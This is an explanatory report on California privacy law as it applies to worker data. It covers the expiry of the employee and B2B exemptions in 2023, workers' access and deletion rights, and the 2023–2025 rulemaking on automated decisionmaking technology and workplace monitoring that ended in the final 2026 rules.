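# Worker data under California's privacy law after the employee exemption expired

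## How worker and business-contact data came under the law, 2018 to 2023

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives California residents rights over the personal information businesses collect about them. The legislature enacted it in June 2018, and it took effect on January 1, 2020. It was the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which amended the CCPA, added new rights and created the agency to write and enforce regulations. The agency now calls itself CalPrivacy.

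For the law's first three years, a temporary employee exemption kept most of its provisions from applying to data about job applicants, employees and contractors. A similar business-to-business (B2B) exemption covered data about people who deal with a business on behalf of another organization, such as a supplier's sales representative. Both exemptions expired on January 1, 2023.

### Which employers the law covers

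A for-profit company that does business in California, and decides why and how to process personal information, falls under the CCPA if it meets any one of three tests:

- it had gross revenue of $26.625 million or more in the preceding year;
- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
- it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

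The revenue figure began at $25 million. The agency adjusts it for inflation every two years (Orrick, *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025*, 2024), and the next adjustment is due in January 2027.

None of the law's tests for coverage depends on how many employees a business has, so a software firm with 30 staff and $30 million in revenue is covered, while a restaurant with 80 workers and $6 million in sales almost certainly is not. Government agencies and most nonprofits are exempt whatever their size, so a county nurse or a charity's caseworker generally has no CCPA rights against their employer. A subsidiary that meets none of the tests itself is still covered if a covered business controls it, shares its branding and passes it personal information.

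California's privacy law covers workers because it defines a "consumer" as any natural person who is a California resident, whether or not that person buys anything. This definition is in the text that took effect in 2023, which Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act* reproduces. BCLP's *Employer CCPA FAQs #1* (2019) noted that, read literally, a store's consumers include its California employees and business contacts along with its customers. The law's list of personal information supports this reading, since it includes employment-related information and inferences about a person's abilities and aptitudes.

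Accounts differ on whether the 2018 act was meant to cover worker data. The California Chamber of Commerce maintains in *California Privacy Rights Act* that the negotiators were explicit about exempting employee and business-to-business data, because other laws already governed it. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, writes in *California Privacy Agency Signals Heightened Focus on Workplace Privacy* that the act applied to workers from the outset, but more or less as an afterthought. The record fits Littler's account better, because business would not have needed a bill in 2019 to remove workers if the 2018 text had already left them out.

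### Two exemptions and a moving deadline

That bill was AB 25, by Assemblymember Ed Chau. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2019), the April draft would have excluded applicants, employees, contractors and agents from the definition of "consumer" for data used in those roles. They would have had no rights over that data under the law, but would have kept their rights as shoppers.

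Organized labor opposed the draft, and the two sides struck a deal that went into the bill on July 11, 2019. Under the terms described in Fisher Phillips' *Employers May Catch Temporary Break on Impending California Privacy Law* (2019), the exemption would last one year, to January 1, 2021, and workers would keep the right to sue over data breaches. Business groups committed to work with labor on workplace privacy legislation, especially on surveillance, in exchange for a later extension or removal of the expiry date. The amended bill also kept employers' duty to tell workers what data they collect and why. Chau wrote that this "mitigates some of the concerns about employers secretly surveilling their employees", but conceded that workers would not get to see the data itself (quoted in SixFifty, 2019). According to IAPP's *Employers receive last minute reprieve from the most onerous CCPA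 compliance obligations* (2019), the year was meant to leave time for what a committee report called a "more narrowly tailored response".

Lawmakers passed the employee exemption and a one-year B2B exemption on September 13, 2019, the last day they could pass such bills that session (Brennan and Takouche, 2019, *California Lawmakers Pass Final Round of CCPA Amendments*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amendments in October.

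The two exemptions differed in scope. The employee exemption removed worker data from all but two of the act's provisions. An employer still had to give a notice at collection, stating what data it collected and why, and was still liable for statutory damages if poor security led to a breach. Perkins Coie told employers in *New California Legislation Enhances Employees’ Privacy Rights* (2019) to expect both from January 1, 2020. The exemption also covered emergency contacts and data needed to run benefits, but no longer applied if the employer used the data outside that context.

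The B2B exemption listed sections of the act that would not apply, including the one requiring notice at collection. Business contacts therefore lost even that notice, but they kept the right to opt out of the sale of their data because the exemption did not list it. Businesses had no duty, however, to post the usual opt-out link for them.

The promised talks on workplace privacy never really took place. Fisher Phillips' *Hedging Their Bets* attributes this to the pandemic, which disrupted the 2020 session, and to Proposition 24, which qualified for the November ballot and would extend both exemptions to January 1, 2023. Legislators passed AB 1281 as a backup. According to the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, it would extend both exemptions to January 1, 2022, but only if voters rejected Proposition 24. Voters approved the proposition, so AB 1281 never became operative and the exemptions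 ran to January 1, 2023.

In 2022, two Assembly bills, AB 2871 and AB 2891, sought to extend the exemptions, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1454* (2022), by Senator Archuleta, proposed to amend the same section of the code. None passed. Orrick (2023) noted that a proposal to extend both exemptions also failed. On August 30, the day before the session closed, Fisher Phillips (2022) told employers to start preparing immediately. The 2019 bargain had therefore produced neither a workplace privacy statute nor a lasting exemption, and on January 1, 2023, a law drafted for shoppers and websites began to apply to personnel files.

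### What changed on January 1, 2023

According to DLA Piper (2023), employers had only notice obligations until the employee exemption expired. They then had to comply with the full law for employees, applicants and contractors and, where relevant, for their dependents and beneficiaries. Business contacts gained the same rights on the same day.

The right to know has the most obvious use at work. A worker can ask which categories of information the employer has collected, where it came from, why the employer collected it and who received it, and can ask for the specific pieces of data. The right to correct is more limited, because an employer may refuse if the disputed information is more likely than not accurate, based on the totality of the circumstances. This standard gives employers considerable room to defend a bad performance review.

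The right to deletion is weaker still. It covers information the business collected from the worker, which may exclude what a supervisor wrote about her. An employer can also keep whatever it needs to meet a legal obligation, perform a contract, protect security or continue internal uses the worker would reasonably expect. CalChamber's *Consumer Rights Under CPRA* advised employers to consult their lawyers about deletion requests, since different retention rules may apply to different employment records.

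Workers can also opt out of the sale of their data, or of its "sharing", which in the CCPA means disclosure for advertising that follows a person across different companies' sites. Sending wage data to a payroll company under a proper service contract is neither a sale nor sharing. Workers' right to limit the use of sensitive personal information covers data that an HR database could hold, including Social Security numbers, precise location, health data, biometric identifiers, immigration status and union membership. But the right applies only when the employer goes beyond a set of permitted uses. The main permitted use is whatever an average consumer "who requests those goods or services" would expect, and it is not obvious how that test applies to someone who has requested a job instead.

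One provision explicitly mentions workers, barring a business from retaliating against an employee, applicant or independent contractor for exercising CCPA rights. Any waiver of these rights in a contract with an employer is void.

Employers also have new duties that apply even when no one makes a request. They may collect, use and keep personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose they disclosed, or to a compatible one. Their notice at collection must state how long they keep each category of data, or how they determine that period.

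### A warehouse employee asks for her file

Suppose a packer at a large private warehouse in Fresno asks her employer on Monday, March 2, 2026 for all the personal information it holds on her. The employer must offer at least two ways to make the request, normally including a toll-free number and, if it has one, its website. It must verify her identity and may require her to use an existing employee account, but it may not make her open a new one. It must confirm receipt within 10 business days, by March 16, and answer the request within 45 calendar days, by April 16. If it needs more time, it can take another 45 days, until May 31, as long as it tells her before the first 45 days end. The request is free, and she can make two in 12 months.

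The employer's answer must include the categories, sources, purposes and recipients of her data, along with the data itself in a form she can read and, where technically feasible, transfer. For a packer, that would plausibly mean her application, schedules and clock-in records, badge swipes, location data from a handheld scanner, productivity figures, and any score or profile the company has derived from them. It must also include data a vendor holds on the employer's behalf, which she has to request from the employer because the vendor may refuse her. By default, a request covers the preceding 12 months. The agency can extend this by regulation to data collected since January 1, 2022, unless retrieving the older material is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. BCLP's *HR Data Is Now Regulated Under California Privacy Law* advised that requests made during 2023, the first year, reached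 back only to January 1 of that year.

The employer may hold back a good deal:

- Her Social Security number, bank account number and passwords, though it must tell her that it has them.
- Communications under legal privilege, and material whose release would restrict its ability to bring or defend legal claims.
- Data generated to help ensure security, which might include some theft-detection logs.
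- Information whose disclosure would harm the rights of other people, such as a coworker who complained about her in confidence.
- Medical records and background-check reports to the extent that other statutes govern them.

If it refuses, it must give her its reasons within the same deadline.

It is less clear whether a worker can get her supervisor's emails about her or the reports she wrote herself. Littler points out that neither the statute nor the later regulations settled whether "specific pieces of personal information" can include an employee's work product. An employer that never kept scanner data has nothing to produce, because the act does not require anyone to keep records in case a worker requests them.

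### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The CCPA left much of the detail to regulation. The Attorney General's department issued the first regulations in August 2020, and Proposition 24 then transferred rulemaking to the new agency. The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each.

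Two sets of rules the agency must write matter especially for work. The first covers access and opt-out rights for automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), including "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules must also cover profiling, which the act expressly defines to include predicting a person's "performance at work". The second requires risk assessments from businesses whose use of data poses a significant risk to privacy. A business must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to the people concerned, and the stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. Final rules were due by law on July 1, 2022, but drafts on ADMT began to appear only in 2023.

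The agency enforces the law through administrative fines and the Attorney General through civil suits, but a business cannot be made to pay both for the same violation. The maximum was originally $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one; the ordinary maximum is now $2,663. Anyone can file a complaint, but neither office represents the person who files it or has to act on it.

A worker whose employer ignores her request cannot sue under the CCPA. The act allows private suits only over data breaches in which a company's poor security exposes certain unencrypted data, such as Social Security numbers. Statutory damages for such a breach can reach $799 per person per incident, up from $750 before the 2025 inflation adjustment. She must usually give the employer 30 days' notice and a chance to cure the violation before claiming these damages. The act also bars anyone from using it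 as the basis for a private suit under another law. Her remedy for everything in the warehouse example therefore depends on whether one of two public offices takes up the case.

### Employers' first responses and the 2023 letters

Employers' preparations started late and consisted mostly of paperwork. In *California Privacy Law Action Items for Employers*, published in November 2022, less than two months before the deadline, Determann, Engfeldt and Tam (2022) advised companies to reissue privacy notices for applicants and staff, prepare to answer requests, and determine whether they sell these people's data. To determine that, a company needs an inventory of what data HR holds and where it goes, and BCLP urged employers to find out how they collect, manage and disclose it. Farella Braun + Martel, in *Employee Data Under the CCPA*, expected covered employers to build online or paper forms,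 an app or a telephone hotline for requests.

Employers also feared that a worker with a grievance would use an access request as a form of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents, before suing. The fear has some basis, since a request is free, needs no lawyer and does not have to state a reason. But a request yields less than discovery would. The worker gets her own personal information, not her coworkers' pay or the privileged memo about her dismissal. The concern has lasted, and a LexBlog post about the agency's later request for comment on employee data describes employers struggling with the "nature, scope, and purpose" of requests, including those from former employees.

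On July 14, 2023, in the first public sign of enforcement, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that his office had sent letters asking large California employers how they were complying with the CCPA for employees and job applicants. Byte Back's *California Attorney General Announces New CCPA Investigative Sweep of Employers* (2023) linked the inquiry directly to the legislature's failure to extend the exemptions.

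Proposition 24's amendments had become enforceable on July 1. But two weeks before Bonta announced his inquiry, the Sacramento Superior Court had ordered the agency to wait a year after each new regulation took effect before enforcing it, according to CalChamber's *Attorney General Investigates California Employers’ CCPA Compliance* (2023). The delay did not affect Bonta's inquiry, which rested on provisions already in force. Foley & Lardner's *California AG Rob Bonta Announces CPRA Enforcement Sweep* interpreted the letters as a sign that he considered employee data open to enforcement without waiting for further regulations. The firm told businesses to draft or review their employee privacy notices immediately and to be ready to comply with workers' requests, "at least as much as makes sense given the context".

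## The draft rules on automated decisions and workplace monitoring, 2023 to 2025

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) published its first draft rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) on November 27, 2023. Its announcement, *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023), described rights to opt out of ADMT and to get information about how a business uses it. Three more versions followed before the board's final vote on July 24, 2025.

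For workers, the drafts differed mainly in which technology counted as ADMT, which employment decisions triggered the rules, and whether monitoring alone entitled a worker to notice and an opt-out. The definition of ADMT and the coverage of monitoring became much narrower over time, while the list of decisions changed less.

| Version | What counted as ADMT | Employment decisions covered | Did monitoring alone trigger notice and opt-out rights? |
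|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Technology used to make or execute a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking" | Employment or contracting "opportunities or compensation", with no detailed list | Yes, for any automated profiling of workers or applicants, with narrow exceptions |
| March 2024 | Technology that executes a decision, or replaces or "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisionmaking | Hiring, work assignment, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal | Yes, for profiling through systematic observation, but employers could often refuse the opt-out |
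| November 2024 | As in March | As in March | As in March |
| May 2025 | Technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decisionmaking | As before, but work assignment only for employees | No, although some monitoring still required a risk assessment |

### The drafts of December 2023 and March 2024

CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) defined automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to include any software that processed personal information as "whole or part of a system" that made or facilitated decisions. A recruiter who only consulted a résumé score would plausibly have been using ADMT. The definition also included profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behavior.

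Under this version, a worker could opt out of profiling even if her employer didn't use the results to make decisions. The examples included keystroke loggers, attention monitors, location and speed trackers, automated emotion assessment and social-media monitoring. An employer could refuse only if it needed the tool for security, fraud prevention or physical safety, or if it had no reasonable alternative for providing something the person had specifically requested. That last exception suited job-matching services better than ordinary employers. The draft's example was a service that must screen thousands of résumés within hours to fill same-day jobs.

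The agency released the next version on February 23, 2024, according to Ankura's *California Releases Updated Draft Regulations on Artificial Intelligence*. Under CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), a tool that assisted a human counted as automated decisionmaking technology only if its output was "a key factor" in the decision. A score met this test if a manager treated it as a primary factor, but might not if she gave it little weight among many other factors.

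The March draft was more explicit about employment decisions. It listed them from hiring to dismissal and gave the example of a rideshare company using ADMT to allocate rides and set drivers' fares and bonuses. But it also introduced exceptions that took back much of the opt-out right. An employer could refuse a worker's opt-out if it used the tool solely for one of these purposes:

- assessing an applicant's ability to do the job, in order to decide whether to hire her;
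- assigning work or setting pay;
- assessing a worker's ability or performance through monitoring.

To rely on any of these, the employer had to show that the tool was necessary for the purpose. It also had to evaluate the tool for accuracy and discrimination, or review the vendor's evaluation, and adopt safeguards. For any significant decision, including promotion and dismissal, it could instead offer an appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the result.

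The draft's definition of "performance at work" excluded union membership, interest in unionizing and a worker's off-duty location. An employer therefore could not have used the performance exception to keep a worker in a program that predicted union sympathies.

### The formal proposal of November 2024

The board discussed the March draft but did not start formal rulemaking. Hunton's *CPPA Board Holds Meeting on Revised Draft Regulations for Risk Assessment* gave July 2024 as the expected start. According to Workforce Bulletin's *California's AI Revolution*, the board started formal rulemaking on November 8, and the agency published its proposal on November 22. Public comment ran until February 19, 2025.

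The CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) kept the March definition, list of decisions and worker exceptions almost word for word. It added an example of ADMT use in which an employer ran a statistical analysis of its best managers' data, then promoted junior staff who shared their traits. In a second new example, a manager used a spreadsheet to total the scores that colleagues had given each candidate. This did not count as using ADMT because the spreadsheet only organized human judgments.

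Under the proposal, an employer would have to give a worker a pre-use notice explaining the tool's purpose, its logic and the role of any human. On request, it would also have to give her the tool's output about her and explain how it had used that output. If it used the tool to cut her pay or to suspend, demote or dismiss her, it would have 15 business days to tell her so and that she could request this information.

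Suppose the Fresno warehouse uses software that ranks packers by scanner speed, and a supervisor relies mainly on the ranking to set bonuses. Under the December 2023 draft, a packer could probably have opted out of the ranking. Under the November 2024 proposal, the employer would have had to notify her, and she could have asked for her ranking, but the employer could have refused to let her opt out if it had evaluated the software. If the employer also planned to use the ranking for dismissals, it would generally have had to offer her either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer.

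### What the labor coalition wanted

A coalition of unions, worker organizations, researchers and digital rights groups wrote to the agency on February 26, 2024, and three more times in 2025. The first letter's signers included the California Labor Federation, SEIU California, the California Nurses Association, the UC Berkeley Labor Center, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. By January 2025 the Communications Workers of America, SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America West and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had joined.

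The coalition said its goal was to set limits on technology that employers often use without workers' knowledge, "not to block innovation." It argued that the rules should cover tools that assist managers as well as fully automated ones, because both can lead to discrimination, work fast enough to cause injury, or the suppression of organizing. It also wanted employers to consult workers when assessing risks, and unions to be able to exercise data rights on their members' behalf.

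For evidence, the letters drew on research and press reports from many industries:

- In warehouses, productivity systems pushed the pace of work to dangerous levels and caused repetitive stress injuries.
- Gig companies used tracking data to set pay, which could fall below the minimum wage after expenses.
- Home care agencies used visit-verification apps to micromanage aides and track them by GPS.
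- Scheduling software gave low-wage workers erratic shifts that ignored their other commitments.
- Some employers used surveillance and predictive algorithms to identify workers who might organize a union.

The letters also described hotel software that sent housekeepers back and forth across a building with heavy carts. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with housekeepers and their union on a redesign that would reduce the workload. The coalition used the case to argue that consulting workers produces better technology.

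These examples show that the harms occur, but not how often. Some of the research came from groups that signed the letters, such as Data & Society, Upturn and Human Impact Partners. The case for disclosure is stronger than the case for any particular limit, because outsiders can hardly measure the effects of tools that employers do not reveal.

The letter of January 9, 2025, proposed detailed amendments to the November text. Its main requests were:

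- **Definition:** Replace the "substantially facilitate" test with the definition in California's State Administrative Manual, which covers tools used to "assist or replace" human discretion and that materially affect people.
- **Notice:** Extend the notice of adverse decisions to discipline and to changes in hours or shifts.
- **Opt-outs:** Delete the exceptions for hiring, for work assignment and pay, and for work profiling.
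- **Human review:** Require an independent human evaluation before a hiring, firing, disciplinary or pay decision if the employer offers an appeal in place of an opt-out, and an answer to any appeal within 14 days.
- **Risk assessments:** Require employers to consult workers and their unions, and let the agency restrict or prohibit uses whose risks outweigh their benefits.

The coalition objected mainly that employers would decide for themselves whether the definition covered their tools. An employer could conclude that a tool did not "substantially" facilitate its decisions and give no notice, and workers would have no reason to question that judgment. In its letter, the coalition cited studies of New York City's law on hiring algorithms as evidence that such fine distinctions are hard to draw in practice.

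### What business and its allies argued

Businesses mainly argued that the draft rules exceeded the agency's legal authority. CalChamber (2025) made this argument in its comments, adding that the rules conflicted with rights and exemptions in existing law and encroached on efforts by the legislature and governor to strike their own balance on ADMT. It also criticized the agency's economic impact assessment. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, also argued that the drafts exceeded the agency's authority (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Stall on Automated Decision-Making Technology Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency*, 2025).

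According to the coalition, 18 state legislators wrote to the agency in February 2025 demanding that it redraft all of its regulations. Legislators also argued that the agency had no mandate to regulate artificial intelligence more broadly, according to Freshfields. An article in the National Law Review listed Governor Newsom, industry groups and state lawmakers among the proposal's opponents.

The argument that the agency lacked authority was much stronger against some provisions than others. Proposition 24 does not mention rules for artificial intelligence in general. It did explicitly instruct the agency to write rules on worker profiling, but left the agency to define ADMT and decide how far the opt-out should extend.

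A wider definition would have raised employers' costs by bringing more ordinary software under the rules. For each covered use, an employer would have had to write notices, answer requests for explanations and either process opt-outs or qualify for an exception. The proposal also required employers to conduct risk assessments and send the agency an abridged version of each. At the board's April 2025 meeting, Julian Cañete of the California Hispanic Chamber of Commerce asked for changes to the risk assessment duties and for all the rules to take effect on January 1, 2028, according to IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*.

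The California Civil Rights Council was also completing regulations on employment discrimination by the same automated tools. Those regulations received final approval on June 30, 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Employers Face New Challenges for HR Data Processing* (2025). The privacy agency's proposal overlapped with them where it required employers to evaluate tools for discrimination, but its notice, access and opt-out rights served other purposes.

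On April 15, 2025, the coalition replied to the argument about authority. It pointed out that many of the groups telling the agency to defer to the legislature were also opposing the legislature's bills on automated decisions. It also protested that Vinhcent Le, whom it called a champion of worker protections, had lost his seat on the board in January.

### The board changes course

By the time the board met on April 4, 2025, the agency had received more than 1,600 pages of comments. Staff presented a new draft with fairly minor changes and later compliance dates. But the board told them to narrow the rules and consider ways to reduce costs, according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). The subjects the board reopened included the definitions of ADMT and "significant decision" and the provisions on work profiling.

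Mactaggart also raised First Amendment concerns about compelled speech and behavioral advertising. The board did not vote on his motion because of concerns about legal privilege, but staff agreed to examine the issue, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025). The agency was also short of time, because state law required it to finish within one year of the formal proposal or start again.

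On May 1 the board voted 5–0 to release a revised text for comment, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025). CPPA's *Notice of Modifications to Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025) set the comment period from May 9 to June 2. The agency also added the Civil Rights Council's employment rules and a study of emotion recognition at work to its record.

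### What the May 2025 revision removed

The largest change was to the definition of ADMT, which now meant technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) explained. The new definition excluded tools that only helped a person decide, even as a key factor. Reed and Favagehi noted that the revision also dropped the definition of artificial intelligence.

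Monitoring alone no longer entitled workers to notice or a right to opt out. It could still require a risk assessment, but only if the employer used systematic observation to infer traits such as ability, performance, health or behavior, according to a separate National Law Review article. Assigning work to independent contractors no longer counted as a significant decision, so rideshare drivers whose apps allocate trips lost a protection that the earlier drafts had explicitly included. Decisions about contractors' pay remained covered.

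The coalition's June 2 letter listed other protections that workers would lose. Employers would no longer have to tell a worker that they had used ADMT to cut her pay or dismiss her, or include the tool's actual output when responding to an access request. They could refuse opt-outs for hiring, work assignment and pay without first evaluating the tool, and they would not have to send the agency abridged risk assessments. The revision also deleted an explicit ban on using personal information for ADMT when the privacy risks outweighed the benefits.

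CPPA staff gave mostly practical reasons for the changes. *Potential Modifications to Proposed Regulations* (2025), the staff presentation to the board, described the ADMT changes as "streamlining" notices and opt-out exceptions, clarifying access responses and giving businesses flexibility on timing. Alston & Bird attributed the revisions to public comments and the board's instructions in April. These reasons explain the simpler paperwork better than they explain the decision to exclude tools on which managers rely heavily. That exclusion reduced the number of businesses with any ADMT duties.

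Staff also gave the board a preliminary economic update. According to the coalition, they estimated that only 10% of businesses covered by the CCPA would be subject to the ADMT rules under the narrower definitions. The coalition concluded that fewer than 10% of workers at covered businesses would be protected. That does not follow, because the businesses that automate decisions may be much larger than average and employ far more than a tenth of those workers.

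If the Fresno packer's supervisor simply applies the ranking, the ADMT rules cover her bonus. If he considers it alongside other information and can depart from it, she has no right under those rules to be told about the software. She could still ask for her score under the ordinary right to know, if she thought to do so.

### Did the agency adopt none of labor's recommendations?

In its June letter, the coalition wrote that "none of the recommendations" it made in January had been adopted. The texts support this on the main points. The coalition had asked for a definition that included tools assisting a human decision, but the agency narrowed the definition. The agency also deleted the notice of adverse decisions, which the coalition had wanted expanded. It kept the exceptions for hiring, work assignment and pay, with fewer conditions, and narrowed provisions on profiling and significant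 decisions that the coalition had supported and asked it to leave unchanged.

The coalition had asked the agency to delete the exception that let employers refuse opt-outs from work profiling. The exception disappeared, but only because workers no longer had a right to opt out of profiling.

In January the coalition had proposed that a human reviewer check important decisions before they took effect. The reviewer would need the expertise to interpret a tool's output and the authority to act independently. The adopted rules define human involvement in similar terms but do not require employers to provide such a reviewer. If an employer does provide one, its tool falls outside the definition of ADMT, so employers can avoid the rules by meeting a standard much like the one labor wanted as a safeguard.

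That definition also weakens the coalition's warning that "even a modicum of human involvement" would exempt a tool, because a manager who approves every recommendation without examining it would not meet the adopted standard. The complaint about self-certification is harder to answer, because the employer still decides first whether its review is good enough, and a worker who receives no notice is unlikely to challenge that decision.

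The coalition's claim that each version had conceded more to business was less well supported. The March 2024 draft narrowed the definition and added exceptions, but it also spelled out the employment decisions covered and required employers to test tools that analyze workers' faces, voices or bodies. The November proposal changed little for workers. Most of the concessions came in one step, between April and May 2025.

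Some businesses remained dissatisfied too. In a May 30 letter (published in CPPA 2025), the California Association of Realtors reaffirmed the concerns it had raised in February. Staff counted about 575 pages of comments from 70 commenters in this round, according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. On July 24, 2025, the board adopted the regulations 5–0 and sent them to the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations before they can take effect.

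## What the final rules require of employers

The Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations on September 22, 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The agency announced the approval the next day in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but employers that already use automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) have until January 1, 2027 to meet the requirements for using it. Employers must notify people before using ADMT on them, let them opt out unless an exception applies, explain on request how they used it, and not retaliate. Separately, they must conduct risk assessments for ADMT and for some kinds of monitoring.

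### Which tools and decisions count

Section 7001(e) of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) defines ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decisionmaking. A tool substantially replaces human decisionmaking if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must:

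- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A supervisor who understands a score but has no power to depart from it does not meet this standard.

Spreadsheets, databases and calculators fall outside the definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) only if they do not replace human decisionmaking. Some commenters also asked the agency to exclude "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants. The agency refused in *FSOR Appendix B*, its responses to public comments, because a business could use such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. A recruiter who searches 2,000 applications for the word "forklift" and never opens the rest may be using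 ADMT to reject them.

The notice, opt-out and access duties apply only when an employer uses ADMT for a significant decision. Under section 7001(ddd), significant decisions about work are those about hiring, work assignment (for employees only), pay, bonuses and other benefits, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination.

The list of significant decisions is exhaustive. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency explained that it changed "includes" to "means" to clarify the scope. A written warning or a poor performance rating is therefore not a significant decision in itself, although it may lead to one. The definition also excludes advertising, so an employer can probably use an algorithm to choose who sees a job ad without triggering these duties.

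### The pre-use notice

Under section 7220, the employer must give a pre-use notice no later than when it collects the data it plans to run through the tool. For a job applicant, that normally means on the application page. If the employer already holds the data for another purpose, such as several years of scanner records, the notice must come before it uses the data for the decision. The employer must present the notice prominently, in plain language, and through the channel it mainly uses to deal with that person.

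The employer's notice must name the specific decision, since a phrase like "to make a significant decision" is too generic. It must also explain which categories of data affect the output, what type of output the tool generates and how the employer uses it. The notice must cover the right to an explanation, the ban on retaliation, how to opt out, and how the employer will make the decision for people who opt out. An employer relying on an exception to the opt-out must identify the exception or, if it offers an appeal instead, explain how to file one.

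When explaining how the tool works, the employer may leave out trade secrets and details that would compromise security, fraud prevention or physical safety. The trade secret exception will probably matter most for tools bought from vendors, which have commercial reasons to keep their scoring formulas private.

One pre-use notice can cover several tools or several uses of the same tool. The regulations give the example of productivity-monitoring software that an employer uses both to allocate work and pay and to choose whom to demote. An employer can also put the pre-use notice in its ordinary notice at collection if it includes everything required.

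### Opting out, and when an employer can refuse

Section 7221 requires employers to offer at least two ways to opt out, and they may not make a worker open an account or go through formal identity verification. If she opts out before the employer starts using the tool on her, the employer may not start. If she opts out later, the employer must stop within 15 business days and tell its vendors to stop too. It must then generally wait 12 months before asking her to reconsider. She can also opt out through an agent who has her signed permission. An agent can be an individual, so a union representative seems to qualify.

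When someone opts out, the employer chooses the alternative to the tool and describes it in the notice. The rules do not specify what the alternative must be.

An employer can refuse an opt-out on any of these grounds:

| Exception | Decisions covered | What the employer must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Human appeal, section 7221(b)(1) | Any significant decision | Designate a reviewer who can interpret the output, considers what the worker submits and has authority to overturn the decision; make the appeal easy to file |
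| Hiring, section 7221(b)(2) | Hiring | Use the tool solely to assess the applicant's ability to perform at work; the tool must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate |
| Work and pay, section 7221(b)(3) | Work assignment for employees; pay, bonuses and benefits | Use the tool solely for assigning work or setting compensation; the tool must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate |

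An employer must offer either an opt-out or an appeal for decisions on promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed an earlier exception for security, fraud prevention and safety, so an employer whose software automatically suspends workers it flags for theft must also offer one or the other.

An appeal follows the same timetable as a request for personal information, so a dismissed worker could wait 90 days for an answer. The rules do not require the employer to put the decision on hold in the meantime.

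The word "solely" limits the other two exceptions. Under section 7001(cc), "performance at work" does not include a person's interest in finding another job. A hiring tool that rejects people it predicts will soon quit would probably not qualify, because it assesses more than their ability to do the work.

The requirement that the tool "works" is vaguer. The regulations set no accuracy threshold and do not require a test, but the exception depends on what the tool does, regardless of what the employer believes. An employer that refuses opt-outs in good faith, then learns that its tool unlawfully discriminates, was not entitled to the exception.

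### Explanations and protection from retaliation

The exceptions affect only the opt-out. A worker who cannot opt out still has the right, under section 7222, to an explanation of how the employer used ADMT on her. After verifying her identity, the employer must explain in plain language its specific purpose for using the tool, the tool's logic and the outcome, including how the employer used the output to reach the decision. The deadlines are the same as for an appeal.

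The explanation must let the worker understand how the tool processed her information to produce its output. It "may include" the parameters and her score, but this section does not require the employer to give her the score. If the employer plans to use the same output for another significant decision, it must explain that too. For example, a driver whose score determines her bonus would learn that her employer also intends to use it to choose whom to lay off.

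Employers may withhold the same trade secrets and security details that they may leave out of the notice. If an employer has used a tool on someone more than four times in 12 months, it can summarize the outputs and the factors behind them instead of explaining each output.

The act's ban on retaliation, in section 1798.125 of the Civil Code (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023), also protects workers who opt out of ADMT or ask for an explanation. Under section 7080, refusing a request for a permitted reason is not discrimination. It is harder to say whether a worker has suffered retaliation if she opts out of automated scheduling and then gets worse shifts from the manual process. That would depend on whether her employer gave her those shifts because she opted out, which she may find difficult to prove.

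### When monitoring requires a risk assessment

Under section 7150(b)(4), an employer needs a risk assessment if it systematically observes applicants, employees or contractors and uses automated processing to draw certain inferences about them from those observations. The listed inferences include ability, performance at work, reliability, health, behavior and movements. The requirement applies even if the employer does not use the inferences to make a decision.

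Section 7001(eee) defines systematic observation as "methodical and regular or continuous observation". Its examples include location trackers, Bluetooth tracking, video and audio recording, and license-plate recognition. Continuous keystroke logging also fits the definition, even though the list, which is illustrative, omits it.

This provision applies if a warehouse runs video of its packing floor through a program that rates each packer's speed. It does not apply if a manager just watches the footage after accidents, because the warehouse is not using software to draw inferences about the packers.

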